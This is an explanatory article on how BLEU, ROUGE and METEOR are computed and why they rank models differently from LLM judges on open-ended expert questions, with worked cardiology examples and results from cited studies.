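# Why BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR disagree with LLM judges on open-ended expert questions

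## The two kinds of score and what it means for them to disagree

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are formulas that score a text automatically. Each compares the text with an example of a good one that somebody wrote beforehand, and the score rises with the words and phrases they share. Their inventors published them between 2002 and 2005 to test machine translation and automatic summaries. Researchers now also apply them to the answers that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give to questions from medicine and other specialist fields. Since 2023 many have asked a second language model to grade the answers, either alongside these formulas or in place of them.

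The two kinds of score often rank the same models differently. Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) report a typical case in *ECG-LLM*. A model they trained on electrocardiography literature ranked first of seven on BLEU and ROUGE, but second, behind the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 3.7, when the language model DeepSeek R1 graded answers to 417 questions.

### Open-ended expert questions

An open-ended question leaves the wording, length and much of the content up to whoever answers it, whereas a multiple-choice question has one right letter that a simple program can check. An open-ended question is an expert question if answering it well requires knowledge of a field.

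Suppose a patient has chest pain, and an electrocardiogram, which traces the heart's electrical activity, shows a raised ST segment (the stretch of the curve just after each main spike). How can a doctor tell a heart attack from pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart? One cardiologist might write, "Look at where the elevation is. A heart attack raises the segment only in the leads facing one coronary artery's territory, often with depression in the opposite leads, while pericarditis raises it almost everywhere." Another might write, "Repeat the tracing. An infarct evolves within minutes to hours, whereas an inflamed pericardium changes over days, and a lowered PR segment early on favours the latter."

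Both answers are sound, and a fuller one would combine them, but apart from "the" and "a" they share only the word "segment". A third cardiologist might begin with blood tests or the patient's history, or might write two pages for a student but two lines for a colleague. The question has many good answers because experts can choose which facts to lead with, how much to explain and which terms to use.

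### Overlap scores

To score such an answer by formula, an evaluator first needs a reference answer, written by an expert or a model, to compare it with. An overlap score is computed from the words or n-grams that the two answers share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "raises the segment" contains two bigrams, "raises the" and "the segment". BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count and weight the shared words and n-grams differently, and the next section gives their formulas.

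IBM researchers published BLEU, the first of the three scores, in 2002 for machine translation, where the reference is a human translation of the same sentence. Until then, a team that wanted to know whether a change had improved its translation system had to pay trained bilingual evaluators. With BLEU, it could test every new version in minutes. BLEU's designers meant it to score a whole test set, and Banerjee and Lavie (2005) pointed out that its scores for single sentences can be meaningless. They built METEOR to fix this and other weaknesses. They designed it to follow human ratings of individual translated sentences, and it counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches.

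*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced the metric of the same name for scoring automatic summaries. Lin was motivated by the time human assessment takes. Even a simple manual check of the summaries at one large evaluation conference would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE counts shared n-grams, as BLEU does, but reverses the comparison to measure mainly how much of the reference summary the automatic one covers. Because a document can have several good summaries, Lin also allowed comparison with more than one reference.

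The source sentence determines nearly everything a good translation must contain, and the source document limits what a summary can contain. The question about the raised ST segment constrains its answers far less, so a low overlap score may mean that an answer is wrong, or only that it takes a different but good approach.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade an answer or choose the better of two. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) cites four papers from that year that used language models to evaluate generated text without a reference to compare it with. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted to compare chatbots, and the name "LLM-as-a-judge" spread with their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

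Users strongly preferred chatbots with extra training in conversation, but these chatbots scored about the same as the models they were built on in the usual tests, which mostly require short answers with one correct solution. Open-ended questions would show the difference, but they came without reference answers, and Zheng and colleagues considered BLEU and ROUGE ineffective for them. In one case they describe, two chatbots are asked for three examples of how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. One repeats a phrase about the money supply three times. The other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picks the second answer and gives its reasons in a paragraph.

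In that example GPT-4 acts as a reference-free judge, which receives only the question and the answers. A reference-guided judge also receives a reference answer, source text or an expert's reasoning. It therefore draws partly on the same reference answer as an overlap score, while a reference-free judge relies on what the model learned in training. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives much the same explanation for the spread of LLM judges as Zheng and colleagues did: fixed references and measures of surface form work poorly as tasks become more complex.

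Zheng and colleagues wanted early LLM judges to be a cheap substitute for human preferences, including those of ordinary users who voted on anonymous chatbots on a public website, Chatbot Arena. A user who asks about a raised ST segment may well prefer the clearer answer to the more accurate one. Expert judgement, meaning ratings or preferences from people qualified in the field of the question, is a stricter standard, and neither BLEU nor the early LLM judges were designed to match it on questions of this kind.

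### The models under comparison

Disagreement between the scores is clearest when researchers compare a general model with a domain-tuned one. A general model has had no special training in a field such as medicine, although the web pages and books in its training data will have included a good deal of it. A domain-tuned model is a general model that its makers have trained further on text or question-answer pairs from one field. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

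Retrieval gives a model access to more knowledge without changing its weights. When a question arrives, a program searches a collection of documents for passages similar to it and gives the model the best matches along with the question. The model can then consult those passages as it writes its answer. Developers can update such a system by replacing documents, whereas a domain-tuned model needs new training.

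### Three senses of disagreement

Two scores can disagree in three ways. They may order individual answers differently. They may produce different model rankings (the order of models by average score over a test set). Or one score may show a difference between two models where the other shows none. Han and Kim (2026) make a similar distinction in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, which compares LLM judges with human votes. They measure agreement on single verdicts, on the ranking of systems, and on statistically significant conclusions about pairs of systems.

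The two scores can disagree in one sense and agree in another, as a made-up example shows. Models A, B and C each answer the same four questions. The overlap score runs from 0 to 100 and the judge's grade from 1 to 10.

| Question | Overlap, A | Overlap, B | Overlap, C | Judge, A | Judge, B | Judge, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
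| 3 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 32 | 28 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 37.5 | 33 | 27 | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

Averaged over all the questions, both scores rank the models A, B, C. But they order the answers the same way only on question 1. On questions 2, 3 and 4, the judge's order is the exact reverse of the overlap order, so the scores disagree on nine of the twelve comparisons between two answers to the same question. Question 1 decides the average ranking because the gaps between its scores are so wide. Without it, the overlap averages rank the models B, A, C, and the judge's averages rank them C, A, B, again the exact reverse.

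Real test sets have hundreds of questions, so no single question carries much weight. Errors that affect all models alike tend to cancel out over many questions, so a score that is poor at grading single answers can still rank models well. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) suggests another reason this can happen. A score may separate bad output from the rest but not average output from good, which is enough to rank two models if one produces more bad output than the other.

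A score can be right about most single answers and still rank two close models wrongly if its mistakes mostly favour one of them. Adding more questions does not cancel out such errors. For this reason, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, object to testing LLM judges only on single responses without regard to which system wrote them. Which level matters depends on the use. A hospital choosing between two models needs the ranking, while a program that withholds bad answers before a doctor sees them needs item-level agreement, meaning agreement on how to order or grade individual answers.

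### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually express agreement between two scores as a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts and not the size of the gaps. Kendall's tau, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. (For verdicts such as "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", Han and Kim use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.)

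In the table, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau between the two model rankings are both 1, and Pearson's correlation between the averages is 0.96. Item-level correlation can be calculated in more than one way. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) correlates the different models' scores on each item, then averages over the items. That gives about −0.5 for the table on any of the three measures. Banerjee and Lavie correlated the scores of all translations by one system, then averaged over the systems. With Pearson's correlation, that gives about +0.4 for the table, partly because model C's answer to question 1 is its worst on both scores. Item-level correlations in two papers can therefore measure quite different things. The first calculation is more relevant when the issue is which model answered a given question better.

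How well two scores agree also depends on which models are compared. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats a warning from earlier work that one very good or very bad system can inflate Pearson's correlation, and that it is better to measure how often a score picks the better of two systems. Kendall's tau already compares systems in pairs. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a fall of 0.22 in tau means that the two scores order four more pairs differently. But weak models can inflate tau too. Suppose two scores rank three strong models in exactly opposite orders, so that tau is −1. Add three weak models that both scores place at the bottom in the same order, and tau rises to 0.6, although the scores still disagree on every pair of strong models, which are the pairs a buyer would find hard to choose between. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025)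 raises this problem for LLM judges of search results and leaves open whether they can detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems. With only three models, two unrelated scores will produce the same ranking one time in six by chance.

### When one score finds no difference

A ranking always puts one model above another, even if the gap between them is due only to which questions happened to be in the test. Researchers usually check for this with the bootstrap. A program draws a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between the two models. It repeats this about a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the gaps lie on the same side of zero, researchers treat the difference as real. In the made-up table, no pair of models passes this test on either score, so the perfect agreement between the two rankings is very weak evidence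 that the scores agree.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, turned this into a measure of agreement between two benchmarks, and it works equally well for two scores. A pair of models counts +1 if both benchmarks separate the two with confidence and in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if at least one of them cannot separate the two. The measure is the average over all pairs. Differences that may be due to chance therefore don't count as agreement or disagreement, but an average near zero can mean either that the benchmarks contradict each other as often as they agree or that they are too imprecise to separate most pairs.

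If an overlap score puts the domain-tuned model clearly ahead and an LLM judge puts the general model clearly ahead, testing more questions will not resolve the disagreement, and somebody has to find out which features of the answers affect each score. If the judge merely finds no difference on 50 questions, testing more could help, because it might find a difference on 500, favoring either model.

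## How BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are computed

One short example is enough to work through BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR by hand. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a heart drug is "the drug prolongs the QT interval and should be stopped". The QT interval is a stretch of the electrocardiogram. It begins when the electrical signal starts to spread through the ventricles, the heart's two lower chambers, and ends when they have recovered and can respond to the next beat. A drug that lengthens it can set off a dangerous heart rhythm. Three models answer the question:

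- **Wrong answer:** "the drug shortens the QT interval and should be stopped"
- **Plain answer:** "stop the drug because it lengthens the QT interval"
- **Technical answer:** "discontinue it because it delays ventricular repolarisation"

Repolarisation is the electrical recovery of the heart muscle, so the technical answer describes the same effect as the reference answer and gives the same advice. The wrong answer gives the right advice but reverses the drug's effect.

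### BLEU

BLEU is based on precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. It calculates precision separately for n-grams of one, two, three and four words. The wrong answer has ten words, nine of which match the reference. The changed word also prevents matches for two of the nine two-word n-grams, three of the eight three-word n-grams and three of the seven four-word n-grams, so the four precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 4/7.

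These counts are "clipped", which means that an n-gram counts as a match no more often than it occurs in the reference answer. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), the BLEU program in a popular Python toolkit, includes the standard example. The reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the" repeated seven times. Without clipping, the precision would be 7/7, because every word of the output occurs in the reference. The reference contains "the" only twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

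BLEU then combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, in a geometric mean. It multiplies them, takes the fourth root, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Papineni and colleagues, who designed BLEU, wrote the formula with logarithms as BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), and *TensorBLEU* (2025) uses the same form. The weights wₙ are normally 1/4 each, which makes the formula equal to the brevity penalty (BP) times the geometric mean of the four n-gram precisions (pₙ).

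The brevity penalty is there because precision alone rewards saying very little. Lee and colleagues' program gives the two-word output "of the" perfect precision for single words and bigrams against a set of full-length reference sentences. If c is the number of words in the answer and r the number in the reference answer, then

BP = 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

BLEU's brevity penalty does not lower the score of an answer at least as long as the reference. If the reference has ten words, a seven-word answer keeps 65% of its score. Banerjee and Lavie explain that BLEU needs this penalty to compensate for not measuring recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. BLEU's designers wanted to match a translation against several references at once, and it is unclear what recall would mean in that case.

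The wrong answer is as long as the reference answer, so its brevity penalty is 1. Its precisions multiply to 1/4, and the fourth root of that gives a BLEU score of 0.71, which is very high for an answer that would mislead a doctor.

### One missing four-gram, and smoothing

The plain answer is correct. Five of its nine words match the reference, as do three of its eight two-word runs and one of its seven three-word runs, "the QT interval", but none of its six four-word runs match. BLEU multiplies the four precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. If the answer used "prolongs" instead of "lengthens", it would contain the matching four-word run "prolongs the QT interval", and its BLEU would be 0.32.

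Over a whole test set of translations, some four-word run nearly always matches. In single answers the problem is common, and programs deal with it by smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small positive number. There are several ways to do this, and the toolkit offers seven. Three of them give the plain answer quite different scores:

| Treatment of the missing four-word match | BLEU of the plain answer |
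|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 |
| Count it as 0.1 of a match | 0.13 |
| Count it as half a match | 0.20 |
| Add 1 to the matches and to the total, for all runs of two words or more | 0.27 |

The last method also changes scores that had no zero in them. It raises the wrong answer's score from 0.71 to 0.74. In an 18-word example by Lee and colleagues, it raises BLEU from 0.41 to 0.45, while two other methods raise it to 0.49. A paper that reports BLEU for single answers without naming the smoothing method therefore omits a detail that can affect the score more than the difference between two models. No method raises the technical answer's score, because that answer shares no words with the reference answer, and in that case the program returns zero without smoothing.

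Banerjee and Lavie objected to BLEU's use of the geometric mean. When they replaced it with an ordinary average of the four precisions, BLEU's correlation with human ratings improved.

### BLEU for a test set and average BLEU

There are two ways to get a single BLEU score for a model. The original method adds up the matches and totals over all answers, then calculates the precisions and the brevity penalty. The other method calculates BLEU for each answer and averages the results.

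If a test set has two questions with the same reference answer, and a model gives the wrong answer to one and the plain answer to the other, BLEU adds together the matches from both answers. The totals are 14 of 19 single words, 10 of 17 two-word runs, 6 of 15 three-word runs and 4 of 13 four-word runs. With a brevity penalty of 0.95, BLEU for the test set is 0.46. The average of the two separate scores, 0.71 and 0, is 0.35, and smoothing by adding 1 would raise that average to 0.51. In an example from Lee and colleagues, two sentences have a BLEU of 0.59 as a set and 0.62 on average.

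Averaging also counts every answer equally, while the original method gives long answers more influence because they contribute more n-grams. If a model does well on questions that call for long answers and badly on the rest, its rank may depend on the method used.

### ROUGE

ROUGE is a family of scores. The basic one, ROUGE-N, divides by the n-grams in the reference answer and not by those in the answer under test, which makes it a measure of recall:

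ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference answer

ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses bigrams. The matching n-grams are the same as for BLEU, so the wrong answer scores 9/10 on ROUGE-1 and 7/9 on ROUGE-2, while the plain answer scores 5/10 and 3/9. When there are several references, Lin scores the text against each one and takes the highest score.

ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between, so it does not require a fixed n. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 because the longest subsequence it shares with the reference is "police the gunman", three words of four. "The gunman kill police" scores 0.50 because it shares only "the gunman". ROUGE-2 scores the two sentences equally,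 since each has one matching bigram.

If LCS is the number of words in that subsequence, m the length of the reference answer and n the length of the answer, then

R = LCS ÷ m and P = LCS ÷ n

F = (1 + β²) × R × P ÷ (R + β² × P)

R is recall, P is precision, and β sets how much more recall counts than precision. For the summarization contests of the time, Lin made β so large that only recall mattered. Many programs today set β to 1, which gives the F1 score, 2PR ÷ (P + R). They also report F1 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. Recall and F1 respond differently to extra words, which matters a great deal when answers are long.

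Every word of the wrong answer except "shortens" appears in the reference in the same order. The longest common subsequence has nine words, so ROUGE-L is 0.90 as both recall and F1. For the plain answer, the longest common subsequence is "the drug the QT interval", which gives a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.53.

For texts of several sentences, Lin defined a second version, which compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the summary and pools the matching words. Suppose the reference is one sentence of five words, numbered 1 to 5. One summary sentence contains words 1, 3 and 5, in that order, and the next contains words 1 and 2. Together they match four of the five words. A program that treats the summary as one long string matches only 1, 3 and 5, because word 2 comes too late. Most expert answers run to several sentences, so the choice of version affects their scores.

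### METEOR

METEOR first pairs words in the answer with words in the reference answer, using each word at most once. It starts with identical words, then pairs words with the same stem, such as "stop" and "stopped", then synonyms. It finds synonyms with WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and accepts two words if any sense of one shares a group with any sense of the other. It does not check whether that sense fits the sentence, and Banerjee and Lavie call this a poor man's method. If several pairings tie for the most pairs, METEOR chooses the one with the fewest crossings. Two pairs cross if their words appear in a different order in the two texts.

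Precision P is then the share of the answer's words that have a partner, and recall R the same share for the reference answer. METEOR combines them in a mean that leans heavily towards recall:

Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

If an answer matches every word of the reference answer but half of the answer's words are unmatched, this formula gives it 0.91. If all of the answer's words are matched but they cover only half of the reference answer, it gets 0.53.

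Up to this point word order has played no part in the score. METEOR brings it in by grouping the paired words into chunks, runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The more chunks there are for a given number of pairs, the more broken up the match is, and the larger the penalty:

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ pairs)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

The penalty reaches its maximum of one half when no two paired words are adjacent in both texts. Banerjee and Lavie chose the constants after some trials and planned to tune them later. Newer versions of METEOR use other values, so its scores, too, depend on the version.

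The wrong answer has nine pairs in two chunks, "the drug" and everything after "shortens". P, R and Fmean are all 0.9. The penalty is only 0.005, so the final score rounds to 0.90. The plain answer gains from stemming, which pairs "stop" with "stopped". It has six pairs in three chunks and scores 0.57, or 0.68 if the synonym list also pairs "lengthens" with "prolongs".

For the technical answer everything depends on one word. If the program reduces "stopped" to "stop" before it looks for synonyms, it can pair it with "discontinue". Then P is 1/7, R is 1/10 and Fmean is 0.10. A single pair is also a single chunk, so the penalty is the full half, and the score is 0.05. If the program looks up only the exact forms, the score is 0. METEOR has no means of crediting the rest of the answer, because "delays ventricular repolarisation" and "prolongs the QT interval" correspond as phrases and not word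 by word. (Embedding scores such as BERTScore compare words by embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context, so that words used in similar ways count as partial matches.)

### The three answers side by side

| Score | Wrong answer | Plain answer | Technical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, no smoothing | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, smoothed by adding 1 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0 |
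| ROUGE-1, recall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1, F1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2, recall | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2, F1 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0 |
| METEOR | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0 or 0.05 |

Every row puts the wrong answer first and the technical answer last or joint last. The example is deliberately extreme, since few models copy a reference answer word for word and reverse its one medical claim. But the cause is general, because all of these formulas count a word the same whether or not the truth of the answer depends on it. Using "shortens" therefore lowers the score no more than using a harmless substitute such as "extends" (unless METEOR recognizes the substitute as a synonym). A doctor, or an LLM judge with some knowledge of cardiology, would check that word first.

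### Different programs, different scores

Before counting words, a program has to split the text into words. This step, called tokenization, includes separating punctuation from words. Suppose the wrong answer ends in a full stop and the reference answer does not. If the program treats the full stop as a separate word, BLEU falls from 0.71 to 0.63. If it leaves the full stop attached, "stopped." no longer matches "stopped", and BLEU is 0.58.

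Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, measured how much text preparation changes BLEU on real translations. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100 and speak of points. One system's German-to-English translations, scored against the same references, got 31.2 with a widely used tokenizer, 31.7 when hyphenated compounds were split as well, and 33.0 with the official script of the field's main annual contest. That 1.8-point range was the largest among twelve language pairs, and the average was about 1 point, more than many papers report as the gain from a new method. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points to the official score. Post could not tell for certain which settings four of seven well-known papers had used.

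Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes the raw text, does its own tokenization, and prints a line recording its settings. *TensorBLEU* describes it as the gold standard for published scores. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that many left out the line of settings and some compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs. In the same review, changing the punctuation and tokenization of a few strong systems' output raised BLEU by several points, although the translations were the same.

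ROUGE scores also depend on the program and its settings. Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most omitted settings needed to compare the scores, and that many used programs with errors. Even in a program without errors, dropping common function words ("the", "and", "should" and "be") lowers the wrong answer's ROUGE-1 from 0.90 to 0.80, and reducing words to their stems raises the plain answer's recall from 0.50 to 0.60.

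When a paper scores every model with the same program and settings, much of their effect is the same for all models. But a BLEU of 0.15 in one paper and 0.20 in another may come from answers of the same quality.

### What the designers tested

Papineni and colleagues validated BLEU on whole test sets, not single sentences. They compared its scores for five sets of translations, two of them by human translators, with human judges' ratings.

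Banerjee and Lavie tested how well METEOR's scores matched human ratings, both for whole systems and for single sentences. They used seven systems' translations of 920 Chinese sentences, with four references for each sentence. Two people had rated every translation for fluency and for how well it conveyed the meaning. Across the seven systems, the Pearson correlation between score and average human rating was 0.96 for METEOR and 0.82 for BLEU. For single sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.33, so its scores accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. On 664 Arabic sentences, it was 0.35. They did not report a sentence-level correlation for BLEU because they thought it unfair to test BLEU on single sentences, which it was not designed to score.

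Some of that weakness comes from the ratings, since two people often disagree about the same sentence. When Banerjee and Lavie adjusted the ratings for differences between raters, the correlations rose to 0.37 and 0.40. Single-word recall, the simplest part of the formula, accounted for most of METEOR's correlation, reaching 0.32 on the Chinese sentences without the word-order penalty. Matching stems and synonyms together raised the full METEOR score's correlation from 0.29 to 0.33.

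Lin compared the average ROUGE and human scores of summarization systems, using three years of data from an annual US government evaluation. On 100-word summaries of single news documents, ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.84 with human scores in the 2001 data and 0.99 in 2002, when graders had judged twice as many summaries per system. On summaries of the same length that drew on several documents, ROUGE-L with one reference reached only 0.49, 0.62 and 0.50 in the three years. ROUGE-1 reached 0.48 in the first year, but 0.86 once Lin removed the function words. The correlation evidently depends more on ROUGE's settings when a summarizer has more freedom in what to include, and an open-ended question leaves even more freedom.

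The human scores in Lin's data also measured coverage of a reference, as ROUGE does, but by meaning rather than wording. Graders went through a human-written summary unit by unit and recorded how much of each unit's content the automatic summary contained. Adding a false statement would not lower a summary's score.

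## What long answers and few references do to overlap scores

The three answers about the heart drug were about as long as the reference answer or slightly shorter. Real answers vary much more in length. If the cardiologist's reference answer is 60 words long, one chatbot may write 300 words and another only 30. Length alone limits how high an overlap score can go, however good the answer is.

### The ceiling that length sets

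Suppose a 300-word answer contains the 60-word reference word for word and adds 240 words of correct, useful detail. No other 300-word answer can score higher on BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR, because all three count each word of the reference at most once.

For ROUGE-1, recall is 60/60 = 1, but precision is 60/300 = 0.2. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 + 1) = 0.33.

For BLEU, the reference has 60 single words, 59 two-word runs, 58 three-word runs and 57 four-word runs. The answer has 300, 299, 298 and 297. Dividing the reference counts by the answer counts gives precisions of 0.200, 0.197, 0.195 and 0.192, and their geometric mean is 0.20. There is no brevity penalty because the answer is longer than the reference.

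METEOR uses the same precision (0.2) and recall (1) as ROUGE-1 but weights recall much more heavily, which gives 10 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71. The matching words form a single chunk, so the word-order penalty is almost zero.

Suppose another answer consists of only the first 30 words of the reference. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. All of BLEU's precisions are 1, so its score equals the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 60/30) = 0.37. METEOR is 10 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 9) = 0.53.

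The same steps give the highest possible scores for other lengths:

| Words in the answer (reference: 60) | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

ROUGE-1 F1 and BLEU score the terse 30-word answer higher than the thorough 300-word one, although the thorough answer contains everything in the terse one. METEOR and ROUGE-1 recall score the thorough answer higher. METEOR penalizes extra length so lightly that an answer ten times as long as the reference has the same maximum score as an answer half as long as the reference. LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so BLEU or ROUGE F1 may rank a thorough model and a terse one differently from a judge, even if both models have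 learned the same facts.

Real answers score far below these ceilings because they use different words from the reference. Extra words can raise their ROUGE F1 by adding matches faster than they lower precision. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) showed this in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* by cutting their own system's answers short. The full answers averaged 187 tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored 24.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. The first half scored 23.4, and the first tenth, about 18 tokens, still scored 17.4. Repeating that first tenth ten times, to restore the original length, raised the score only to 18.2. Length helped mainly by adding new words, but most of the score came from the first sentence or so.

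### What unrelated texts score

A score of 17 for 18 tokens seems less impressive when compared with the score of a text on the wrong subject. The ten most common English words, such as "the", "of", "and" and "to", make up roughly a quarter of ordinary prose. A ten-word answer contains two or three of them, which may not be in the reference. But two 300-word texts each contain about 75 occurrences of these words, in similar proportions. They will share perhaps 60 of those occurrences, enough for a ROUGE-1 of 0.2, even if one text is about pericarditis and the other is about boats.

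Krishna and colleagues tested how much of a ROUGE-L score such matches can account for. They used ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of things like why almost all boats are white. They scored two kinds of text that made no attempt to answer the question, and compared them with their own system and two earlier ones, RAG and BART + DPR, all of which used retrieval:

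| Text scored as the answer | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| A random answer from the training data | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 | not available |

On the test questions, both fake answers beat RAG and came within two points of BART + DPR. The best system also scored higher than the longest human answer, measured against the other human answers to the same question. But volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

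The human answers were at some disadvantage because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, which lowers the overlap. Most of the volunteers were computer science students, who found it hard to judge whether technical answers were correct. The systems are also outdated, and today's models write far better answers. But copying a question requires no model, so a good system's ROUGE-L still has to be compared with the score of a copied question.

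In *RECOM*, published in June 2026, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues measured chance overlap for newer models. They sampled 15,000 questions posted in September 2025 on another Reddit forum, r/AskReddit, along with all the direct replies to each. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered the questions in under 50 words. The team dropped every question that any model refused, which left 11,528. They scored each answer against every reply to its question and kept the highest score. Then they shuffled the answers so that each was paired with the replies to a different question, and scored them again.

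| Score (0 to 100) | Real pairs, lowest to highest model | Shuffled pairs, average |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words only | 21.1 to 22.6 | 16.6 |
| BLEU, up to four-word runs | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 22.2 to 25.1 | 15.2 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 5.4 to 7.2 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 |

Every model scored higher on real pairs than on shuffled ones on every metric, so overlap does reflect whether an answer is on topic. But the shuffled answers kept about three quarters of the single-word BLEU score and nearly two thirds of ROUGE-L. They kept only about a quarter of ROUGE-2, because two-word sequences match by chance less often.

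The five models' scores were much closer to each other than to those of the shuffled answers. On single-word BLEU, every gap between models was under 0.14 standard deviations, which is negligible. The largest gap on ROUGE-L was 0.40. The ranking also changed with the metric, with Falcon3-10B leading on single-word BLEU and Qwen2.5-7B on four-word BLEU.

The models may have been about equally good. Krishnappa and colleagues had three LLM judges (Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B) grade the answers to 1,000 of the questions, and the judges also gave the models similar scores. On how well an answer reflected the replies, the largest gap between two models was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the judge. The judges were far better at spotting shuffled answers, which averaged 1.2 on a relevance scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for real answers. No people rated the answers,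 so the study cannot show whether the overlap scores missed real differences in quality.

r/AskReddit is mostly for opinions ("What is the least stressful job?"), and its replies include jokes and anecdotes, so they differ from expert answers. Chance overlap is probably higher in a specialist test set, since two answers about different heart conditions will share "patient", "symptoms" and "treatment" as well as "the" and "of". A team could easily measure this by shuffling its own answers in the same way.

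### One reference is one sample

A reference answer is one of the answers an expert might have given, so the overlap score depends partly on which one the evaluator happened to get. If one of the two cardiologists who answered the question about the raised ST segment supplies the reference, a model answer that follows the other's reasoning scores close to zero.

*References Matter* (2025) used three datasets to score human summaries against other people's summaries of the same document. The average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100, although datasets of this kind treat every one of these summaries as an example of good work. In one dataset of news articles, the best and worst human summaries of the same article differed by an average of about 35 points on ROUGE-1, while the outputs of all the summarization systems differed by less than 20.

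They then ranked the systems using one randomly chosen reference per document, and repeated this 100 times. With BLEU and ROUGE, the correlation between pairs of rankings ranged from very weak to moderate, and was sometimes negative. Scores that compare meaning more than wording, such as BLEURT (a language model trained on human ratings), gave more stable rankings. Answers to open-ended expert questions can vary more than summaries, which have to stick to a source document, so their rankings could well depend even more on the choice of reference.

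The obvious remedy is to collect more references, and *References Matter* found that correlation with human ratings tends to rise with their number. ROUGE and METEOR usually score the answer against each reference separately and keep the highest score, while BLEU pools the n-grams of all the references and bases its brevity penalty on the one closest in length to the answer.

Having five references largely removes BLEU's ceiling for long, thorough answers but doesn't raise the ceiling for ROUGE-1 F1 or METEOR. Suppose five experts each write 60 words on different aspects of a question, and a 300-word answer consists of all five texts joined end to end. ROUGE-1 F1 and METEOR still compare the answer with one text at a time and give 0.33 and 0.71, as before. BLEU can reach 0.98, because only the word sequences that cross from one text into the next fail to match. In practice, clipping would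 lower the BLEU score, since all five texts would use words like "the" and "of".

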